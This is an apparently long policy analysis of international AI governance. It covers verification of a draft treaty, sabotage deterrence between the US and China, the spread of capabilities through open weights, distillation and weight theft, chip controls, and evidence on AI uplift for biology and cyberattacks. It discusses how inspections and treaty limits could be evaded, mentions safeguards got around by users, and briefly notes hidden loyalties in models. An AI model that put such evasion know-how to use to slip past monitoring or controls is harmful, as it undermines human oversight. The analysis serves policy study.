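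Monitoring training runs offers an indirect check on banned research. The runs are allowed to use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done such research. This would catch only people who use their discovery in a declared run, and a careful cheat would avoid doing that.

Undetected research would also undermine the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a violation that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 370 in three years, and satellites probably couldn't find a site that small. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites would become unworkable before tracking new chips or guarding known sites did.

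Automated research makes an agreement harder to check. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. METR has since attributed most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to the use of AI. If permitted models can do banned research, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask those models to do, as well as training in data centres. That would be far more intrusive, and Scher and colleagues warn that it might be impossible.

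Research bans would also raise questions of free speech. The United States has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. It might have done so after the government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

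### Nuclear inspectors and Soviet germs

Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can miss secret weapons programmes, and governments may fail to stop those that inspectors detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. But before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. Governments responded by giving inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities in states that agreed to it. In North Korea, inspectors found evidence of undeclared plutonium and asked to investigate, but the government refused. It later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

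The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and other countries had no right to enter the plant and check. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

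This history should lower expectations of whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reason that even a secret project whose work is carefully divided involves many people who might talk. The Soviet programme involved far more people than a frontier lab needs, yet no insider exposed it for well over a decade. An AI project might need only months to succeed. Fear of extinction could make AI researchers more willing to speak, especially since the draft offers them and their families asylum, but this is untested.

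AI training resembles the nuclear case because it depends on scarce equipment and large sites. Algorithmic research is closer to the biological case, since a small laboratory doing banned work can look like one doing permitted work. The parties to a treaty could therefore verify limits on large training runs with some confidence, but they would have serious doubts about whether limits on research were being followed.

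### What happens if someone cheats?

A country might leave an accord or secretly break it to gain a decisive lead, which is known as breakout. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so breakout could happen quickly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit of $10^{24}$ operations in less than three hours and reach $10^{26}$ in about 12 days. Neither amount is known to be enough for superintelligence, but other countries might have only days or weeks to react.

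Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues reject this because it would also end many safe uses of AI. They would instead let the council cap chip production. Any country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

A government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures countries could add, such as switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. These would make breakout harder, but each country would have to trust its rival not to disable its AI industry during an unrelated dispute.

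When one member suspects another of a violation, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council can then demand more monitoring, order the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may use "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities. They must explain publicly what they are attacking and why, and stop once the danger is over. They may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

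An accused country's promise not to retaliate is probably the least believable part of the draft. The council also needs consensus to act, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves. If one caught the other cheating, it would have to accept the violation or act alone. Enforcement between the two strongest members would depend on the threat of sabotage, which some strategists already propose relying on without a treaty.

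### Could fear of sabotage prevent a race?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project by corrupting training runs or attacking data centres. The state might lose control of the superintelligence, which would put every other state's survival at risk, or keep control and use it to dominate them all. Knowing that rivals had reason to respond with sabotage, no state would openly try for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

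The threat can work only if a rival detects the decisive project in time. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war, especially when there is no obvious point at which to attack. Recent evidence supports him, since METR reported wide uncertainty about how much AI was speeding up research even with inside access to Anthropic. A foreign spy agency might steal better documents than METR had, but it would still have to interpret them.

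The threat also has to be credible. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A saboteur might not need to hit all of them, since corrupting a few important training runs could be enough to delay the other country's work, though not necessarily to stop it. The Stuxnet cyberattack, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, yet both countries were bombing Iran's nuclear sites 15 years later. Unlike China and the United States, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

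A state that expects sabotage could try to finish building superintelligence before the attack comes. If the superintelligence then allowed it to block the attack, the threat would have encouraged the race it was supposed to prevent.

Finally, the conflict has to stay limited. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. Mazarr also calls the Cold War comparison misleading. Nuclear deterrence made striking first pointless because each side could retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on the threat to strike first.

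In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone made this a doctrine. Governments could make the danger easier to manage by agreeing on red lines and reducing uncertainty about each other's projects. The original strategy also proposed clear steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities. Their argument is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it deals less well with the problem of detection. Red lines help only if each side can tell when the other has crossed them, so a stable version of MAIM would need much of the verification that a treaty does.

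Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep up in AI, improve its intelligence gathering and make its society more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which would give one country complete control. If he is right, neither side will face a moment when it must strike or surrender. A sudden intelligence explosion would undermine his argument, and he accepts that wrongly believing in one could also be dangerous.

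His plan also conflicts with verification. Mazarr wants to hide and disperse AI facilities so that nobody can destroy them in a first strike, while MIRI's draft would gather chips into a manageable number of declared sites so that inspectors can watch them. Concentrated sites are easier to check and easier to bomb, so each country would have to decide whether it feared a secret project more than a sudden attack.

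### What must exist before a jump

Under MIRI's timetable, governments would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, and those above 100 by the hundredth. Bringing the smaller clusters covered by the agreement under monitoring would take up to two years. The timetable assumes that governments have already located the larger sites and trained inspectors. If a leap in capability took only a few months and governments had not prepared, much of the monitoring would start too late.

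Checking an agreement first requires a register of chips, because it is far easier for a factory or seller to record a serial number than for an inspector to find the chip years later. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight existing proposals focused more on guarding monitored sites than on discovering hidden ones, although discovery is likely to fail first. Governments could start with domestic sales records and reporting rules without waiting for a treaty.

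The technical methods need more time. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought secure monitoring features inside chips were still two to five years away, and putting them into existing chips could take another year or two. Scher and Thiergart also want work to begin early on computing facilities that both sides trust and on protecting model weights from theft. Someone who stole a dangerous model's weights wouldn't need to carry out a banned training run.

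MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking hardware at home and funding research on verification. They would then open secure channels and warn each other of large training runs. Joint tests of inspection methods would come later, alongside negotiations on limits. The incident channel announced in September is a small part of this plan. A joint trial at one data centre in each country needn't wait for the negotiations. Engineers could try to cheat the inspections to learn which methods fail, and neither government would have to stop training.

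If none of this is ready when a jump begins, the most dependable check will be to switch off the largest data centres and station inspectors inside. Governments would have to do that just as their economies and armed forces were starting to depend on those data centres, and they still couldn't check any sites they hadn't found.

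## How fast do powerful AI capabilities spread?

MIRI's draft treaty relies on inspectors watching large data centres. This works only while nobody can build or run a dangerous model without such a data centre. How long that remains true depends on how fast a capability spreads beyond the lab that first achieved it.

When someone uses a model through a service, the developer can refuse their requests or close their account. In June the US government cut off access to two Anthropic models within hours. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Someone who can build such a model can also improve it, which takes far more chips, data and skill than running a copy.

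Running even a copied model requires hardware. The Chinese lab Z.AI, also called Zhipu, designed its next flagship model with about 3 trillion learned numbers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. At one byte per number, a model that size would fill the memory of about 38 H100 chips, which cost roughly $1.2 million at 2025 prices. A company could buy those chips, but most individuals would have to rent them.

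### How an ability gets out

AI capabilities spread fastest through open release, since anyone can download the weights within hours. Rivals can also catch up through their own research, helped by published papers and by staff they hire from the leader.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, requires only access to a service that provides those answers. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture.

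Capabilities spread when a model's weights are stolen or leaked. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and someone posted them online within about a week. Capabilities also spread as computing gets cheaper, because people with smaller budgets can then afford them.

These routes can combine. If a lab distils a closed model and publishes the new model's weights, anyone can download a model with some of the original's abilities, even though the original's developer only sold access.

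### How far behind are open models?

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they used for the comparison. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. An earlier edition of the comparison put the average lag at three months.

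Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It tried Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, then on simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because there are few of them and they have no defenders.

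| Test | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |

AISI had measured a longer cyber lag, of 6 to 10 months, for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. This suggests the gap may have widened again somewhat, but the two organisations use different tests, so it isn't proof.

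All these lags run from one public release to another. They leave out whatever the leading labs are using internally, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer. They also depend on what a few Chinese companies choose to publish. Alibaba already offers its large Qwen3-Max model only as a service. If Moonshot and Z.AI did the same with their best models, the open-weight lag would grow even though Chinese labs would be no less capable.

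### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Estimates of falling costs vary enormously, partly because some measure the price of using a model and others the computing needed to train one.

According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the lowest price of a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that prices for a fixed level of performance were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These declines reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and thinner profit margins as well as better algorithms.

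Prices for cyberattack skills have fallen too. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, on short tasks that both models always solved. It calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for V4-Pro, using advertised prices, which may differ from the actual cost of the computing. V4-Pro did worse in the simulated attacks, so it is a cheap substitute for only some of the work.

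Training costs fall more slowly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the yearly improvement was fourfold. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the improvement appears only in large models, so a small group with a small budget may have gained much less than the average suggests.

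Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion today. If the compute needed falls threefold or sixfold a year, the cost after three years, in millions of dollars, is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{3^3} \approx 37 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1{,}000}{6^3} \approx 4.6$$

Many companies and almost any state could afford $37 million, and a rich individual or a successful criminal gang could afford $4.6 million.

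This arithmetic leaves out several obstacles and expenses. The builder must gather the data, find people who know how to run a large training job, and obtain the chips, which may be illegal to buy. It must also pay for failed experiments and for running the finished model. The calculation also assumes that better methods become public. If the leading labs keep their discoveries secret, costs will fall more slowly for everyone else than for them. Cheaper chips, however, would bring the total down further.

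### Do chip controls slow China down?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese labs have responded partly by renting the chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to stop this, and the rule took effect three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. Data centres that already have such customers need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship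 Chinese SI models* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance" in a single data centre or several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, its main model of January 2026, with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A lab that rented all 760 chips could repeat that run in three to seven months, depending on the chips' efficiency. GPT-5, at Epoch's more speculative estimate of $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, would take three to seven years. The rule therefore leaves a lab enough computing power to train a model like K2.5 slowly, but not a large new flagship.

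ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents abroad about a fifth of its AI computing power, and a third of the portion suitable for training the most advanced models. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the overall share could be a quarter by the end of 2026. These numbers are all uncertain, and ChinaTalk had put the overall share above a third in April, before it changed its estimation model.

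In ChinaTalk's model, blocking another tenth of this rented computing delays China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. How much the rule will block is very uncertain, because BIS will decide licences case by case and has exempted computing used only for commercial recommendation systems. The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, which might claim that exemption. The rule also doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia.

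There is some direct evidence that chip shortages slow Chinese labs. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said a lack of computing power had repeatedly held up their research in the past year, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. That is an unnamed source's forecast, made a week after the rule took effect. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 was already running late for other reasons, so its delay is little evidence of the rule's effect so far.

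Critics such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang argue that export controls push China to make its own chips sooner. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei's processors, but Huawei plans to make only about 750,000 of its latest chip this year, well below demand. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

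Rhodium Group, a research firm, modelled both policies in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026). It compared all the AI computing installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies. Its estimates of the American advantage in 2030 are:

| US policy | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Sell China supervised remote access | 5 times | 3 times |
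| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If strict controls caused Chinese chipmaking to take off, America would end up with a fivefold advantage, the same as if it had sold access and Chinese chipmaking had stayed weak. But strict controls would also double America's advantage in 2027, to 12-fold, which matters a great deal to anyone who expects a capability jump before 2030.

A country's advantage in computing doesn't reliably predict how far ahead it is in AI capability. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and followers had no other way to catch up, having one-sixth of the leader's computing would put them about 20 months behind. The measured lags are much shorter. Followers can copy the leader's work, and American computing is divided among several labs and millions of customers.

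### Guarding the weights and holding models back

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways attackers could try to steal a lab's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff. The highest of its five security levels is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. A simple defense is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At one megabyte a second, a 3-terabyte set of weights would take about five weeks to copy, which gives guards time to notice the theft.

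It is hard to tell whether such measures work, since successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet. Chinese developers would have had little need to send Claude millions of questions in their distillation campaigns if they already had its weights. This is weak evidence that security has held against those companies, but it isn't evidence about Chinese intelligence agencies. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that cutting off labs' access to chips will make them try harder to steal weights.

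American law has also moved away from treating model weights as a controlled export. The November rule removed an export category that the Biden administration had created for them in January 2025. The government had never enforced it, so removing it has little immediate effect, but a future government that wanted to restrict exports of weights this way would have to recreate the category.

Labs can make distillation harder by detecting and blocking suspicious accounts. One of Reuters' sources said such safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5, and another said they had slowed Moonshot. But Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, so a single lab's safeguards achieve little if an equally good model is easier to copy elsewhere. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation mostly affects the later refinement of a model, so it slows interim updates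 first, while limits on computing power affect the large early training runs behind new flagship models.

If a company withholds a model altogether, rivals can't learn from its answers. In April 2026, Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which customers could use, showed one of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart tested it on 41 vulnerabilities from the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Rivals could use GPT-5.5, so access alone evidently hadn't let them close the gap in three months. Nobody can yet say how much longer it would have taken if both April models had stayed private.

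### Would a jump lengthen the lag?

Earlier leaps in AI capability spread at very different speeds. Using a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* estimates that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. After OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, DeepSeek took four months to release R1, a capable open reasoning model, though R1 had not fully caught up.

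Matching GPT-4 took a great deal of computing power. Reasoning depended more on an idea, and Epoch AI estimates that an updated R1 used only about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. A jump that comes from a better method should therefore spread faster than one that depends on huge data centres, unless the lab keeps the method secret. AISI warns that the narrowing gap it measured up to mid-2026 doesn't predict whether open models will match the April leap as quickly.

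An intelligence explosion would probably lengthen the time others need to build an equivalent model. The leader would run AI researchers on its own chips, so followers short of chips could do less research as well as less training. The leader could also keep the models and their discoveries inside the company. But followers would have AI researchers too, and the open models of that time might be good enough to help them partly catch up.

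A leap in capability could also make powerful AI spread faster, through theft. The further one lab suddenly pulls ahead, the more a thief gains by taking its model weights, and a single theft would give a rival state years of progress at once. AISI describes the present lag as a short period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Defenders could lose that time without knowing it, because a state that stole the weights would be unlikely to announce it.

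## Is wide access safer than access for a few?

Other developers can copy most AI abilities within months, so governments and labs can usually delay wide access but not prevent it. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on which danger is greater. Some people fear what one malicious person could do with a powerful model, while others fear what a company or government could do if it alone had one.

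### One person in ten million

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument against wide access in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. But physicists didn't choose this difficulty, and an easier method might have existed.

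In the imagined world, a few people would destroy many cities out of hatred or delusion, to extort money, or just to see what happened, even though nearly everyone else would be horrified. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. The threat of punishment doesn't stop them, and no police force can watch everyone. He hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless governments greatly strengthen policing or global cooperation. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

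Some invented numbers show how this could apply to AI. Suppose a billion people can use a dangerous model, one in 10 million of them tries to cause mass harm in a given year, and 1% of the attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is

$$10^9 \times 10^{-7} \times 0.01 = 1$$

That is 100 attempts a year and, on average, one success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 63%. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the group that nothing would deter. If one in a million made an attempt each year, the same calculation would give an average of ten successes a year.

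| Number | Value in the example | Policies that try to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1 billion | Keeping weights secret, vetting users |
| Share who attempt mass harm | 1 in 10 million | Policing, punishment, closing suspicious accounts |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 1% | Models that refuse, DNA screening, software patches |
| Damage from each success | Not in the formula | Vaccines, protective equipment, backups |

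Small improvements may achieve little. Halving any of the first three numbers cuts the chance of a success from 63% to 39%, but if the expected number of successes were actually 100, halving it would still leave a disaster almost certain. Bostrom similarly argues that halving the number of apocalyptic people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how destructive a new technology would be.

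The formula counts every attack, including those that would have happened without AI, so only the increase is a reason to restrict access. It also treats the success rate as fixed, although wide access gives defenders better tools too.

It also doesn't cover the dangers of restricting access. Bostrom describes a separate kind of vulnerability in which a few powerful actors gain by striking first, and ordinary self-interest is enough to make them do it. If five organisations held the strongest AI and each had a 1% chance of badly abusing it in any year, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would do so within a decade.

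### The case for spreading it

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as air filters, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. If people can protect themselves, they depend less on a central authority that might turn against them. Bostrom's paper also recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Buterin and Bostrom disagree more about what to do if protection is impossible, since Bostrom is then willing to consider very intrusive policing. Besides defensive technologies, Buterin suggested in 2025 preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two in an emergency.

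Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that safety doesn't require keeping AI scarce. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They would put most defences outside the model. When someone asks a model to write a polite request for payment, the prompt doesn't show whether the email will be part of a fraud, but the recipient's email filter can check who sent it and where its links lead. They also warn that if everybody relies on a few models, a flaw in one can affect every product built on it.

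Their approach is more convincing for fraud than for pandemics. A bank can lose money to a thousand frauds, learn from them and improve its checks, but a society might not recover from one engineered pandemic in time to learn from it. If AI progress becomes as fast as the Anthropic figures suggest it could, attackers may also strike before organisations have adapted.

Restricting AI also has drawbacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that limits block good uses as well as bad ones and become harder to maintain as more developers appear. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium was a physical bottleneck that governments could control. Chips are a weaker bottleneck for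 AI, and people also need them for harmless work.

Outsiders can find faults that a developer missed or preferred to ignore. They don't always need the weights. The Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards did it as users. Hidden loyalties of the kind Hadshar and Davidson fear, though, might be much easier to find with access to the weights. But when someone finds a dangerous fault in an open-weight model, the developer can't repair the copies already in use.

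Poorer countries also benefit from models they can run themselves. A health ministry can adapt a model to a local language and keep patients' records in the country, and no foreign government can switch the model off. The country still needs chips, electricity and engineers, so open weights reduce its dependence on American companies but don't end it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 letter that open models are safer because more people examine them, and because governments and large companies can use their greater computing power to hold off small attackers. That defence could work in cyberspace, where both sides use computers, but not against a biological virus that has already begun to spread. A year later, though, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that developing AI in the open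 was the way to make it safe.

Both men's companies benefit from openness. Meta earns its money from advertising, so free models hurt Meta less than they hurt competitors that sell access, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, because a free model almost as good as theirs lowers the price they can charge. These commercial motives are a reason to check both sides' claims against independent evidence.

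### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders when both spend the same amount, and it differs between fields. People worry most about biology, because a pathogen can multiply after its release.

AI systems already outscore many experts on written tests. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

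A laboratory trial produced much less impressive results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety filters.

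Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, compared with five of the 76 without AI.

| Share completing the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The one-person difference could easily be due to chance. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. From the combined results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the example above, a 1.4-fold increase would raise the expected number of successes from 1 to 1.4.

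But AI could also change how many people try. Participants with AI were more likely to start tasks and got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though they didn't finish more often. Many would-be attackers probably give up before they enter a laboratory. This trial couldn't measure how many of them AI would encourage to continue, because it gave participants a working laboratory, the materials and pay.

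The trial is poor evidence about later models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right DNA fragments, but only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied, so bad advice may have held people back as well as poor laboratory skill. People who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, in which case 41% overstates what the others would have achieved with the same choices.

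The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues think a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect, but nobody appears to have published one yet.

Newer systems can also do work that the 2025 participants had to do themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can run some biological design software with little human help and could also let experts test far more designs. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory. If attackers could rent such a laboratory, their lack of manual skill would matter less. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only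 basic laboratory skills anyway.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Those forecasts deserve some scepticism because the people asked about the 2025 trial greatly overestimated how many novices would finish.

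Defenders gain from AI too. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will use AI to speed up the search for vaccines and medicines, and will try to prevent AI's use in weapons. But AI speeds up vaccine design much more than it speeds up trials, manufacturing and distribution, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. I therefore think biology favours attackers at present, although the only large laboratory trial suggests that mid-2025 models helped novices only modestly.

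Limiting access to the largest models wouldn't remove this danger, because small models trained on genetic data can also be powerful. The same Hindustan Times report says that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used one family of these models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

### Software: who patches first?

An attacker and a program's owner can use the same tool to find flaws in the program. The owner has some advantages, because it can search the code before releasing the program, and once it fixes a flaw, millions of copies can update automatically. If AI makes flaws easy to find, careful developers might eventually remove most of the ones that attackers rely on.

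But a fix protects nobody until someone installs it. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, released a fix for a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax hadn't installed it by May, when attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. AI can shorten that comparison from days to hours, but it can't make a hospital replace a machine whose manufacturer no longer issues updates.

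Wide access to hacking tools therefore does the least harm where updates are automatic, as on phones and web browsers, and the most where updates depend on owners who neglect their machines. It also helps defenders that a lab's list of trusted partners would leave out, such as volunteers who maintain free software. The best time to widen access is after owners have had a chance to repair the most important programs. AISI measured a leap in cyberattack skills in April, so giving everyone the tools on the first day would probably help attackers more than defenders.

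### A head start for defenders

Labs already give some defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Google DeepMind plans to give Britain's new biosecurity laboratory similar access to its models. When the danger is unclear, a lab has good reason to start with narrow access, because it can widen access later but can't take back weights once people have downloaded them.

The main objection is that someone has to choose the defenders. Large companies have the lawyers and contacts to be chosen, while a small hospital or a foreign researcher may not. Vetting can also fail. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, although he died before any trial.

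In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the delay between the first model with a dangerous ability and that ability's spread to everyone. She distinguishes limits on the most advanced systems from limits on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Governments can keep watching the most advanced systems because those always need enormous computing power. A fixed ability keeps getting cheaper, so keeping it scarce requires inspecting more and more people. If uranium needed less enrichment every year, she suggests, inspectors would eventually have to worry about traces in anyone's soil.

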